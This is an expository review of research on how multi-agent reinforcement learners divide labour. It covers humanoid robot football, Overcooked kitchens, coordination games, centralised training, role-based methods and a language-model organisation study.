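*Physical Self-Play* (2026), a September announcement by the robotics company Skild AI, describes a football policy that learned by playing against recent versions of itself. The policy trained for 140 years of simulated play before the company transferred it to a real humanoid. Its only objective was to score, but it learned to dribble past an opponent, shield the ball and tackle. These are individual skills, and Skild AI mentions no teammates, though it says its next release will explore larger teams. Similarly, *SkillX* (2026) trained one policy to dribble, trap the ball and shoot, and tested it on a single real humanoid.

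The match with full teams took place at RoboCup, an international robotics competition whose founders hope robots will beat the human world champions at soccer by 2050. On 5 July 2026, two German teams, B-Human and HTWK Robots, played what RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the first 11-a-side match between humanoid robots. DFKI, a German research centre that runs B-Human with the University of Bremen, reports that the match lasted one half and that B-Human won 4–0, helped by its passing.

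*B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) reports that B-Human's robots used reinforcement learning for walking, kicking and getting up after a fall. The team's programmers wrote the rules for formations, roles and passing. The president of the RoboCup Federation, quoted in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (Smith, 2026), credits new hardware and "the new level of intelligence provided by AI", which could give the impression that the robots had learned to play as a team.

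The robots first choose a formation by majority vote, based on where the ball has been and how many players are available. Each robot then calculates which teammate should take which position, making the longest distance any robot has to travel as short as possible. Suppose A is 1 m from the left position and 5 m from the right one, while B is 5 m from the left and 8 m from the right. Sending A left and B right gives a total of 9 m, but B has to travel 8 m. The program instead sends A right and B left, which raises the total to 10 m but means neither robot travels more than 5 m.

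With ten outfield players, there are about 3.6 million ways to assign the positions. Checking all of them took 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which is too slow for robots that update their decisions 60 times per second, so Hasselbring and colleagues switched to a method about 7,000 times faster.

One robot goes for the ball, usually the one that can get behind it soonest. The others stay in their own areas and look for good positions there. When choosing a pass, the robot with the ball estimates the chance that a pass to each teammate succeeds and the chance that the teammate then scores, and multiplies the two. It shoots instead if that is more likely to produce a goal.

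These programmed roles mostly depend on the situation, like the learned ones in simulated humanoid football. The exception is the goalkeeper, whose player number determines its role. In B-Human's software before 2022, a robot that chased the ball gave up its place in the formation to another robot. Now it keeps that place while it chases, which spreads the team out and makes passing more useful. The programmers also had to guard against no robot going for the ball. Robots can have different estimates of where the ball is, so the program is designed to favour sending two of them over sending none.

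It is less clear how HTWK Robots coordinated its players. In March, before the tournament, Tilgner, Seering and colleagues (2026) set out the team's plans in *HTWK Robots*. The team intended to use machine learning for vision, walking, dribbling and kicking, but the paper doesn't mention learned team tactics.

B-Human won all of its regular matches in 2026, so its hand-written tactics are a strong benchmark for learned ones. Its software keeps these tactics separate from the learned walking and kicking, so researchers could make a fair comparison by replacing only the tactics with a learned policy and having the two versions play each other on the same robots.

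## When do independent learners divide labour, and when do they fail to?

Independent learners divide labour usefully when splitting the jobs both earns more reward than having everyone do everything and can be reached by the agents through trial and error. Researchers can use a task's layout and the way it rewards a team to partly predict whether a split will earn more. Whether the learners find that split depends largely on what distinguishes them from one another.

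### Can two cooks make soup at once?

Mieczkowski and colleagues adapt Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to estimate how much faster a program runs on several processors when only part of it can run in parallel. They ask how much a team gains if another cook makes whole soups alongside the first. If the gain is small, they expect the cooks to do better as specialists. For a task with *m* subtasks, the predicted speed-up is

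$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(i)/s_i}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\min(N, B_i)}{\min(N-1, B_i)}$$

Here f(i) is the share of the total time that subtask *i* takes, N is the number of cooks, and B_i is how many of them can work on the subtask at once. With two cooks, s_i is 2 if both can work on the subtask and 1 if only one can.

Suppose a one-onion soup takes 20 steps: 4 to bring the onion to the pot, 10 to cook, 3 to bring a bowl and 3 to serve.

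| Kitchen | Subtasks that only one cook can do at a time | Sum in the formula | Speed-up S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pots, open floor | none | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| One pot, open floor | cooking | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 1.33 |
| One pot, narrow gap between onions and pot | cooking, bringing the onion | 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 | 1.18 |

In the first kitchen, two generalists make soup twice as fast as one. In the last kitchen, adding a second generalist increases the speed by only 18%, so it may be better for one cook to handle onions and the other to handle bowls and serving.

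The formula doesn't calculate how fast the specialists would be, so a low S suggests specialising without showing that it is faster. It also assumes that subtasks happen one after another, whereas in a real kitchen a cook can fetch a bowl while the soup is on the stove. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and add that their model doesn't cover generalists who switch roles.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the prediction in 3,200 Overcooked kitchens with 14 floor plans and five recipes. In each kitchen, two agents learned with *PPO*, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The researchers repeated the training five times and analysed the pair with the highest reward. They scored specialisation from 0, when both agents perform the same mix of actions, to 1, when the agents share no actions.

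About three quarters of the pairs scored at least 0.5. The average was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two. It rose from 0.61 in the least congested floor plans to 0.86 in the most congested. Extra bowls or serving windows made no clear difference. Specialisation was lower where the predicted speed-up was higher, with a moderate correlation of −0.49.

Larger kitchens also produced more specialists, which the formula doesn't explain. A second experiment therefore kept every kitchen at 5 × 5 cells. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the average score was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two.

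### When the cooks miss the better strategy

In the third experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the effect of kitchen size directly by adding empty space without changing the best strategy. For three-onion soup, that strategy was for both cooks to work as generalists. The cooks could walk into the new space in some kitchens, but it was closed off in others.

| Kitchen for three-onion soup | Average specialisation | Average reward |
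|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.31 | 13.7 |
| Largest, added space open | 0.75 | 6.7 |
| Largest, added space closed off | 0.71 | 6.5 |

The cooks earned about half as much reward in the largest kitchens, even when they couldn't enter the added space. With one-onion soup, reward didn't fall reliably as the kitchen grew, so the problem seems to arise from combining a large space with a long chain of subtasks.

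Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that agents settle for specialising because a cook who learns only part of the job has less to explore. This is plausible, but their specialisation score can't distinguish a specialist from a cook who has barely learned anything. Suppose A makes one-onion soups alone, dividing its actions equally among picking up the onion, putting it in the pot, picking up a bowl, filling it and serving. B picks up one bowl and then stands still. The pair scores 0.61, which counts as specialised, because the score depends only on each cook's mix of actions and not on how many it performs.

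The averages for specialisation also exclude runs in which the cooks did nothing useful, which left only five of the ten runs in the largest closed-off kitchen. The fall in reward is therefore firmer evidence than the rise in specialisation. It shows that the learners missed a better strategy, but not that they found a worse division of labour.

### The shape of the reward

A split can also pay because of how a task turns effort into reward. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, study teams in which each agent divides one unit of effort among several jobs. One function, T, turns the agents' efforts on a job into a result for that job. Another, U, combines the results into the team's reward:

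$$R = U\big(T(a_1), \dots, T(a_M)\big)$$

Here a_j lists every agent's effort on job *j*, and M is the number of jobs. Amir and colleagues define the *heterogeneity gain* as the best reward agents can earn when their efforts may differ, minus the best they can earn when all must divide their effort the same way. The table gives the gain for two agents and two jobs.

| Result of each job | Team reward | Best with identical efforts | Best with different efforts | Gain |
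|---|---|---|---|---|
| effort of the agent who does most | worse of the two jobs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| effort of the agent who does most | average of the two jobs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| average effort | worse of the two jobs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| effort of the agent who does least | worse of the two jobs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| effort of the agent who does most | better of the two jobs | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Guarding a goal and chasing a ball may resemble the first row. One good defender is nearly as useful as two, and a team that neglects either job loses. If two agents each split their effort evenly between the jobs, the result for each job is 0.5, compared with 1 if each agent takes a different job.

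The third row changes if each agent must put all its effort into one job. Identical agents then leave a job undone and earn 0, while agents that take different jobs earn 0.5.

Whether dividing labour helps generally depends on whether concentrating effort on a job produces more than spreading it among agents. For example, if a job's result is the sum of the agents' squared efforts, two agents giving half their effort each produce 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while one giving all its effort produces 1. A function is *Schur-convex* if it never falls as a fixed total is spread more unequally, and *Schur-concave* if it never rises. Amir and colleagues prove that if T, the function that turns efforts into a job's result, is Schur-concave, the gain from dividing labour is zero.

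If T is strictly Schur-convex and the team's reward rises with every job's result, the team gains from agents following different plans unless the best identical plan puts every agent on the same job. For example, with squared efforts and a reward equal to the sum of the two results, two agents get a reward of 2 whether they work on the same job or on separate jobs. Splitting up increases the reward only if the reward also favours getting both jobs done.

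Amir and colleagues tested these predictions by training teams with either separate networks or one shared network. In a game of tag, two learned chasers pursued two programmed escapees. When the reward required the chasers to catch both escapees, and either chaser could catch each one, teams with separate networks earned 3.47 more reward than teams with a shared network. In theory, a reward based on the average number caught also favours splitting up, but the measured gain was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 1.44, which only weakly supports the prediction.

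In a football drill, one agent had to attend to the ball and the other to an opponent. Separate networks again helped under the two rewards that should favour a split (by 1.76 and 1.18) and made almost no difference under two that shouldn't. The drill also included an ordinary football reward that the theory doesn't cover, so the predictions may hold somewhat beyond the cases covered by the proofs.

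The analysis assumes agents with equal abilities and doesn't cover narrow gaps or single pots, where the kitchen formula helps. "Identical" refers to the agents' behaviour, so a split that lasts a few seconds counts as a difference. Amir and colleagues point out that even when a reward favours different behaviour, a learning algorithm isn't guaranteed to learn that behaviour.

### A game with two jobs

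A very small game shows how learners find a split. Two agents each choose job A or job B. They both receive 1 if they choose different jobs and 0 if they choose the same one. If the first agent chooses A with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, their expected reward is

$$R(p,q) = p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq$$

The first agent's reward changes with *p* at the rate 1 − 2*q*, so it gains by choosing A more often if its partner chooses A less than half the time. The same holds for the second agent, with the rate 1 − 2*p*. If both choose A half the time, both rates are zero and neither agent gains by changing how often it chooses A.

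This balance is unstable. Let x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2, so that R = 1/2 − 2xy. Learners that follow their own rates move according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2x$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{d(x-y)}{dt} = 2(x-y)$$

so any difference between the agents grows exponentially. Adding the equations shows that any preference they share shrinks at the same rate. Suppose p = 0.51, q = 0.50, and each agent changes its probability by a tenth of its rate at every update. The difference grows by 20% each time, and after 26 updates one agent always chooses A and the other always chooses B.

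Which agent gets which job depends on chance. Two learners that started with the same probability and made the same updates would stay alike and drift to 50:50. In practice, they learn from random samples of play, so they soon differ.

If the agents share a policy and nothing tells them apart, p always equals q, so the reward is 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 0.5. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove this limit for the same game, which they call the XOR game, in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They also prove that learners with separate policies can reach a reward of 1.

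### A cue can replace a separate network

Suppose that at any moment one agent is nearer the ball, and both can see which one it is. A shared policy can choose A with probability *a* when near and probability *b* when far. The reward is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), the same formula as before, with "near" and "far" in place of the two agents. Learning therefore gives the near and far agents different jobs, just as it did for the two separate agents earlier, and the reward reaches 1. Because the job depends on position, the agents swap jobs when they swap places.

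The cue must be reliable. If each of two agents independently misjudges who is nearer 10% of the time, they choose different jobs only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time.

Memory can also supply a cue. Suppose two clones choose jobs at random in the first round, keep them if they earned a reward, and choose at random again if they didn't. On average they fail once before they settle, so over ten rounds they earn about 0.9 per round.

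Amir and colleagues studied how a cue affected simulated agents that had to cover different goals. With a shared network and no information about each other, both agents headed for the midpoint between the goals. When the researchers added a sensor that detected nearby agents, the advantage of separate networks shrank as the sensor's range increased. A cue isn't always enough, though, as with the agents that shared one adapter in the 2026 Cleanup experiment.

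Random partners also change the result for separate networks. If half of a population of 32 always choose A and half always choose B, two players drawn at random choose different jobs with probability 16/31, or 52%, barely better than the 50% they would get by tossing coins. If players instead choose using a cue such as distance from the ball, every pair can earn 1. This helps explain why populations with changing partners produced mostly situational roles, while predators who always hunted together developed lasting preferences.

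### When the safe choice wins

The two-job game is easier to learn because any small change towards the right strategy improves the result. The *climbing game*, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, is harder. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the amount in the table.

| | A chooses a | A chooses b | A chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B chooses a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
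| **B chooses b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B chooses c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both choose *a*. But while A is still choosing at random, B earns an average of −6.3 from *a*, −5.7 from *b* and 1.7 from *c*. B therefore learns to choose *c*, and A does the same for similar reasons.

Once both choose *c*, B can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to *b*. A can then raise it to 7 by also switching to *b*. They are then stuck, because an agent that tries *a* alone loses 30. If B chooses only between *a* and *b*, *a* is A's best choice only when B chooses it more than 77% of the time.

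In *relative overgeneralisation*, an agent prefers an action that works tolerably well with many partner behaviours to one that works excellently with the right behaviour but badly with others. The same problem arises with a long pass, which is worth learning only if a teammate runs to receive it, while the run is worth learning only if somebody passes.

*A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a milder example. One agent first chooses between a safe option that gives a reward of 7 and a risky one. If it chooses the risky one, each agent picks one of two actions, and they earn 8 if both pick the second, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Agents that pick at random earn 2.5 on average. If both agents are equally likely to pick the second action, that probability must exceed about 93% before the risky option has a higher average reward than the safe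 one. Until then, choosing the safe option is sensible, but it deprives the agents of the practice they need.

### Idle partners and unclear credit

One agent can also learn to stay out of the way. Suppose agent B makes six soups per match when it works alone. When agent A moves around at random, it blocks B and they make four. If A stood still, they would make six, and if A became a skilled cook, they would make nine. Standing still is easier for A to learn than cooking, but an agent that stands still doesn't get the practice it needs to become useful.

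Agents can stand idle even when effort carries no penalty, unlike predators that freeload to save energy. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) reports a "lazy agent problem" in agents with separate networks. In one task, agents that shared a network and received information about each agent's role learned perfectly.

A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agent earned it. If each agent's choice is good or bad with equal probability, and the team earns one point per good choice, an agent's own choice changes the reward by one point. Its teammates' choices add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in a team of two and 1.5 points in a team of ten. An agent in the larger team therefore needs about nine times as many matches to detect the effect of its own choice equally well.

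OpenAI used a "team spirit" setting for Dota 2 to shift gradually from individual to shared rewards. This was one way to balance clear credit for each agent's actions against the incentive to do supporting work.

### Does centralised training solve these problems?

In theory, centralised training should help most when it is unclear which agent's actions earned the reward. A network with information about every agent's situation can estimate the expected reward, which gives each agent a better baseline for judging its actions. In *value decomposition*, a popular form of centralised training, the algorithm learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the whole team. Each agent can then act alone by choosing its highest-valued action.

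However, value decomposition has trouble with the two-job game. Fu and colleagues consider methods that require the team's best choices to match the agents' individual best choices. If the first agent's values favour A, such a method can't also treat "first agent B, second agent A" as a best choice, although it is one. If neither agent favours a job, the method rates all four combinations as equally good, including the two that earn nothing.

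Fu and colleagues prove that such methods can't represent the game's rewards, whether or not the agents share networks. The methods may still play it well, since one that undervalued one of the two solutions could choose the other every time. But the proof shows that central information doesn't remove every obstacle to dividing labour. Central information also doesn't always prevent agents from favouring safe choices. In the game with a safe reward of 7, a method that adds up the agents' values underestimates the risky option and chooses the safe one.

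In 2020, de Witt and colleagues reported that independent PPO, a simpler method in which each agent estimates future reward from its own observations, could match centralised methods in many StarCraft battles. Fu and colleagues cite this as one of several studies in which PPO did surprisingly well against value decomposition.

These results are weaker evidence about independent learners in the sense used here. In the main comparisons in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), all agents on a team shared one network. "Independent" in this literature often means only that no network receives information about the whole battle. A separate test in the 2021 study used the same algorithm but gave each agent its own networks.

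| StarCraft battle | Median win rate, shared networks | Median win rate, separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two stalkers and three zealots on each side | 100% | 99.1% |
| Three stalkers and five zealots on each side | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| Five marines against six | 89.1% | 44.4% |
| Six hydralisks against eight zealots | 88.3% | 11.4% |

Separate networks do slightly worse than a shared network in the easiest battle and much worse in the hardest ones. This is probably because each separate network learns from only one agent's experience, while a shared network learns from every agent's. StarCraft units can also divide work without separate networks, using their positions, health and types as cues.

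By contrast, Fu and colleagues found that individual or agent-specific policies improved on standard PPO in many of their StarCraft and Google Research Football scenarios. The studies don't show how much of this disagreement comes from the choice of battles, the amount of training or the exact method.

Separate networks also learn more slowly when agents need to act alike. In another experiment by Amir and colleagues, eight agents chose among eight tasks and earned a reward only if they all chose the same one. After the same amount of training, separate networks earned 0.75 less than a shared network, out of a possible 1.

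Central information didn't improve coordination in small hunts on a grid, but it may matter more in long games where much is hidden from view, such as hide-and-seek. It seems best to treat shared networks and central information as separate choices. Agents that share a network learn faster, but they need a cue before they can take different jobs. Central information can clarify which agent's actions earned a reward without supplying that cue.

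### Building roles into the learning method

Some researchers add roles to a shared network to try to get the benefits of both shared and separate networks. According to Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) in *R3DM*, the 2020 method ROMA was the first to compute a role for each agent from its observations and past actions. The role is a short list of numbers that the shared policy receives as an extra input.

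Goel and colleagues argue that basing roles only on agents' past experience can leave them doing the same job. Suppose two drones start side by side and there are two fires. The drones have seen the same things, so they are likely to receive the same role and fly to the same fire. Goel and colleagues' method, R3DM, therefore gives agents an extra reward when their role affects what they do and see next.

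The method first sorts agents' histories into groups and learns roles that distinguish the groups. It also trains two networks to predict an agent's next observation, one of which knows the agent's role. In simplified form, part of the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{role}} = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{next observation} \mid \text{history, action, role})}{p(\text{next observation} \mid \text{history, action})}$$

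If knowing the role raises the predicted probability of what a drone sees next from 0.5 to 0.9, this term is log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85, and if the role makes no difference, it is 0. A similar term rewards roles that change the drone's choice of action.

Goel and colleagues report that their method's win rates in difficult StarCraft battles were up to 20% higher than those of earlier role-based methods. The roles can change during a battle, so they are situational. But they aren't emergent in the sense used here, because the algorithm rewards agents for behaving differently according to their role.

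The extra reward makes roles matter, but it doesn't determine which agent takes which role. If two drones have identical histories and draw their roles independently, they face the two-job game again and will take different roles at most half the time on the first draw. To do better than that, they need some other difference between them, or a little time for their histories to diverge.

Encouraging agents to behave differently from one another can also be a mistake. In an open kitchen with two pots, two generalists may work better than two specialists. The humanoid footballers gained nothing from extra rewards for passing and spreading out, which is another reason to be careful about rewarding teamwork directly.

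### Avalon-M1: learning which roles to hire

In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses the roles. For each task, one copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists, writing a job title and description for each. The agents coordinate through a message board and shared files. The tasks range from building software to financial research.

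All copies have the same weights but differ in their job descriptions and in what they have read and done so far. The job description therefore works like the "near" and "far" cue in the two-job game. During training, every agent in an organisation gets the same credit for the total reward, and the algorithm does not estimate each agent's contribution. A time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel.

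The way the model divided work changed over 200 steps of training.

| Measure | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| "Lead Engineer" roles among hires for software projects | about 1% | 11% |
| Opening software plans that give each agent a component to build | 71% | 36% |
| Opening software plans in which one agent builds and others test or review | 22% | 49% |
| Organisations in which at least one agent reviews another's work | 40% | 67% |

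The lead engineers used tools to produce work about twice as often as other specialists, and made only 6.5% of their tool calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Lead roles also became more common on EdgeBench, a set of long research and engineering problems outside the training tasks.

The model learned to prefer lead engineers without being told to, but the researchers supplied much of the structure by instructing the chief executive to plan roles and penalising organisations that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed. Training therefore changed which roles the model used and how it used them, but it didn't create the division into roles. The agents also weren't independent learners, because one model learned from the experience of all of them.

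Zarov and colleagues conclude that shared credit is enough to train useful organisations. They didn't compare it with a method that estimates each agent's contribution, so such a method might still work better. The organisation's benefit was modest. With eight specialists, the trained model averaged 3.6 percentage points higher than a single agent across 16 benchmarks. On the tasks where the organisation did better, a single agent that wrote as much text recovered about four fifths of the gain.

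The clearer benefit was speed, as the parallelisability argument suggests. The organisation reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed to write the same amount. It helped most with research and professional work that agents could divide, and it didn't help on coding benchmarks. The share of the agents' time spent on coordination rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight.

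Training on a collective reward didn't make the model better at every kind of cooperation. Zarov and colleagues tested it on a *stag hunt*, in which eight agents each choose between a small guaranteed reward and a larger one that requires at least six of them to choose it. The share choosing the larger reward fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward more often, but didn't use more openly self-interested language. As in the climbing game, they moved towards a choice that gives a reward regardless of what their partners do.

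## What separates the video-game results from the physical ones?

Agents have learned to share work in both kinds of environment, but the humanoid footballers needed much more preparation than the video-game players. Liu and colleagues contrast their work with Capture the Flag, which has discrete controls, and with earlier physical studies that found division of labour using much simpler bodies. The evidence gives little support to discrete controls as an explanation and more to the difference in bodies. It also suggests a third factor, how much of a tag, a capture or a pass the game engine carries out for the player.

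### Five environments side by side

The table compares the main experiments. The *critic* is the network that estimates an agent's future reward during training.

| | Capture the Flag | Dota 2 | Hide-and-seek | Football, simple bodies | Football, humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 540 combinations of discrete controls | thousands of discrete actions | discretised forces, plus grab and lock | 3 continuous forces | 56 continuous joint positions |
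| Time per decision | 0.067 s | 0.13 s | not given | 0.05 s | 0.03 s |
| Observations | first-person images | numbers for all the team can see | numbers for what is in view | numbers for the whole pitch | numbers for the player's own joints and the whole pitch |
| Match length | 5 minutes | until a main building falls | 240 steps | up to 45 s | 45 s |
| Teammates in training | changing partners | copies of one network | copies of one network | changing partners | a clone |
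| Critic's information | the agent's own | the team's shared view | the whole scene | the player's own | the player's own |
| Rewards | 13 game events, weights evolved | individual rewards mixed with the team average | +1 or −1 for the whole team at each step | goals and two shaping rewards, weights evolved | similar, but only the nearest teammate earns the reward for approaching the ball |
| Skills practised beforehand | none | none | none | none | human movements and four drills |
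| Experience | 2 billion steps in all | about ten months of training | 31.7 billion steps until hiders locked the ramps away | 5 billion steps until players began to spread out | 17.5 billion steps of drills, then 1.5 billion until players began to spread out |
| Evidence of roles | one agent guarded, followed and camped in the same match | some heroes attacked while others were busy elsewhere | hiders fetched separate boxes and passed boxes to each other | players spread out and made more long passes | one player stayed near the ball while the other often moved upfield |

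A feature is unlikely to explain a gap between video games and physical simulations if it varies just as much within each group. For instance, agents had changing partners in Capture the Flag and in simple-body football, while the other three experiments used copies as teammates. One video game and one physical simulation used critics with extra information. Only the Capture-the-Flag agents had to work from images, and they still learned to play as a team with less experience than most of the others.

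This is only a rough filter, because some explanations will fit by chance when there are five experiments and so many differences between them. Comparing pairs of experiments that have more in common gives better evidence.

### Does discrete control make teamwork easier?

Control in Capture the Flag was discrete partly because Jaderberg and colleagues limited turning and looking to a few fixed angles. The other controls, such as walking and tagging, have only two or three settings in the game itself.

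Hide-and-seek is the most useful case for separating the effects of controls from those of physics. Its agents are spheres in MuJoCo, the simulator that both football studies used. They push themselves along two axes and turn around a third, so their bodies resemble those of the 2019 footballers. But the hide-and-seek agents have discrete control, choosing each force from a short list, while the footballers can set any value. Both kinds of agent learned to coordinate without practising any skills first, so team play can emerge without discrete control.

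Discrete control didn't make hide-and-seek quick to learn, either. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the standard agents needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, before the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, while the whole Capture-the-Flag population played about 15 billion steps of matches. The games are too different for this to show that discrete control is a disadvantage, and the hide-and-seek agents also shared a network and trained with a critic that had access to the full environment state.

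Research on single agents offers a more direct test, because researchers can take a continuous task and make its controls discrete. *Learning Agents With Prioritization and Parameter Noise* (2024) gives the usual objections that this approach scales badly, loses fine control and depends too much on how coarse the settings are. It scales badly because an agent with *K* settings for each of *M* controls has K^M combinations to choose from.

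This would hardly matter for the simple footballers, because eight settings for each of their three controls would give 8³ = 512 combinations, slightly fewer than in Capture the Flag. But even three settings per joint would give the humanoids 3^56, or about 5 × 10^26, combinations.

Researchers have found several ways around this:

- **Restrict the combinations.** *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) used three settings per control for most tasks. For a simulated manipulator, it let the agent drive only one motor at a time. A humanoid with this restriction would have just 113 actions (two for each joint, plus doing nothing), but it could hardly run by moving one joint at a time.
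- **Choose one control after another.** *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* (2017) reports good results with this method on tasks up to and including a humanoid. The price is a longer chain of decisions. A humanoid footballer would need 56 choices for every 30 milliseconds of movement.
- **Learn a short list of useful actions.** *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021) derived the list from demonstrations and let it change with the situation. On robotics tasks, this did better than the leading continuous methods of the time.

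*Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019) calls discretisation "simple yet powerful" for algorithms that learn from an agent's latest experience. These results suggest that moving between discrete and continuous control is easy, at least for a single agent, but none of them shows how doing so affects teamwork.

The success of the learned list also suggests that having useful options matters more than having a countable number of them. The humanoids' motor module, which took continuous inputs, and the four-legged robots' list of ready-made skills both served a similar purpose.

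### Does a difficult body get in the way?

The two football studies are the best pair for judging how the players' bodies affect teamwork. Both use two-a-side matches, the same simulator and similar rewards, and Liu and colleagues measured spacing, passing and the influence of teammates in much the same way in both.

The simple players learned to pass without any drills, but humanoids trained without drills got stuck with poor techniques such as rolling. A body that was difficult to control therefore made it much harder for players to reach the point where teamwork could help.

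Once they could move well, players with either body progressed similarly, from crowding the ball to spreading out. The body seems to have affected how hard teamwork was to learn more than what kind of teamwork emerged.

However, Liu and colleagues changed more than the body between the two studies. The learning algorithm was different, the population was half the size, and teammates were clones instead of changing partners. At least two other changes probably made it easier for the humanoids to spread out. Only the nearest teammate earned the reward for approaching the ball, and collisions made crowding a greater disadvantage. Without those two changes, the humanoids might have taken longer to stop crowding, so the comparison may understate the effect of the body.

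### What does a pass or a guard demand?

Some jobs in Capture the Flag are easy to carry out once an agent has decided to do them. To guard a base, an agent walks there, turns until an opponent is near the centre of its view, and presses a button to tag. Jaderberg and colleagues counted an opponent as taggable when it was inside a 10-degree cone. To pick up a flag, an agent only has to touch it. Agents still have to aim and find their way, but the game engine handles their balance, steps and grip on the flag.

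Players in simulated football can't pass by pressing a button. The passer has to reach the ball, face the right way and strike it with the right force, and the receiver has to get to where the ball is going. A well-chosen pass will often fail if either player is clumsy.

This affects which jobs are worth learning. Suppose B has the ball, and A can either join the chase or wait upfield. Joining the chase raises the team's chance of scoring by 3 percentage points. Waiting raises it by 20 percentage points, but only if a pass arrives.

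| Share of B's passes that arrive | Gain if A waits upfield | Gain if A chases | Better choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 3 points | chase |
| 15% | 3 points | 3 points | either |
| 50% | 10 points | 3 points | wait |

With these invented numbers, A should chase until B can complete 15% of its passes. A's best job depends on B's skill with the ball, even if A moves perfectly. This obstacle would never arise in a game that executed every pass at the press of a button.

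Hide-and-seek falls between the two. Agents need physical force to move a box, but a single action attaches them to the nearest object in front of them, and another locks that object in place. Building a shelter would be much harder if hiders had to grip each box and wedge it against a wall.

These simple actions were enough for a clear division of labour in one variant of the game, where hiders had to protect food from seekers. While the seekers were still unable to move, two hiders pushed them into a corner. The third followed at a distance, then grabbed a box to help trap the seekers without blocking its teammates' way out. Extra hiders helped less in the main game, where teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider and teams of three locked 36% more.

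The amount of work the engine does fits the overall pattern better than the type of control does. The engine does the most in the two video games, less in hide-and-seek and the least in humanoid football. But its role is hard to separate from the difficulty of controlling the body, because a body that is harder to control also makes kicking harder.

The humanoids practised kicking to a target in drills, but the match players started with new, randomly initialised networks and had to relearn those skills. Their early crowding around the ball therefore doesn't show whether skilled kickers would have spread out sooner.

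### How much experience did teamwork take?

Counts of training steps are misleading here because a step lasts a different time in each environment. The table converts them into simulated time.

| Training | Steps | Seconds per step | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag, whole training | 2 billion | 0.067 | 4.2 years |
| Simple-body football, until players began to spread out | 5 billion | 0.05 | 7.9 years |
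| Humanoid football, matches until players began to spread out | 1.5 billion | 0.03 | 1.4 years |
| Humanoid football, the four drills | 17.5 billion | 0.03 | 16.6 years |
| Humanoid football, drills and matches together | 19 billion | 0.03 | 18.1 years |

The humanoids moved on from chasing the ball in less than a fifth of the time the simple players took if you count only matches, but they took more than twice as long if you include the drills. Three of the drills lasted 5 billion steps each, and an easier one, following a target, lasted 2.5 billion.

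The 18 years don't include the practice at imitating human movement that came before the drills. But no single player trained for all 18 years, because separate players learned the four drills.

The figure for simple bodies is even less certain, because it includes repeats of the same experience. If the algorithm used each step six times on average, the 7.9 years would shrink to 1.3, slightly less than the humanoids' 1.4 years of matches. The humanoids could therefore appear to have used less experience only because the two studies counted steps differently.

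The two football studies also used different learning algorithms, which may need different amounts of experience to learn the same thing. The Capture-the-Flag figure covers all of training, but the agents showed some team behaviours much earlier. The table's figures of four years for the video game and eight for football therefore don't measure how long teamwork takes to learn.

The table shows that most of the humanoids' known practice went into movement and ball skills. Matches played before the players began to spread out made up only about 8% of the total.

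### Do the differences come from the games themselves?

Guarding, camping and following are the best-known team behaviours in Capture the Flag, while football studies focus on spacing and passing. Part of this difference comes from the rules, since Capture the Flag gives each team a flag to protect and has no ball to pass.

What players can see may also matter. A Capture-the-Flag agent has to be near its base to see who is approaching, whereas a footballer in these studies receives the positions of the ball and all the players, even those behind it. Liu and colleagues suggest that having this information probably discourages their humanoids from staying back, and that replacing it with vision could lead to dedicated defensive roles. Their environment already supports first-person images, so researchers could test this without building a new one.

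The length of a step also affects how far ahead an agent plans. A ten-second attack takes 150 decisions in Capture the Flag, 200 in simple-body football and 333 in humanoid football. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a goal at the end would keep 22%, 13% and 4% of its value respectively. Both football studies let population-based training adjust the discount factors, which could make up for shorter steps. But using the same factor in all three environments would make the humanoids much more short-sighted, and researchers might wrongly attribute the effect to the humanoids' bodies.

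The published Capture-the-Flag results also have no equivalent of football's division-of-labour score, so nobody can tell which team divided its work more.

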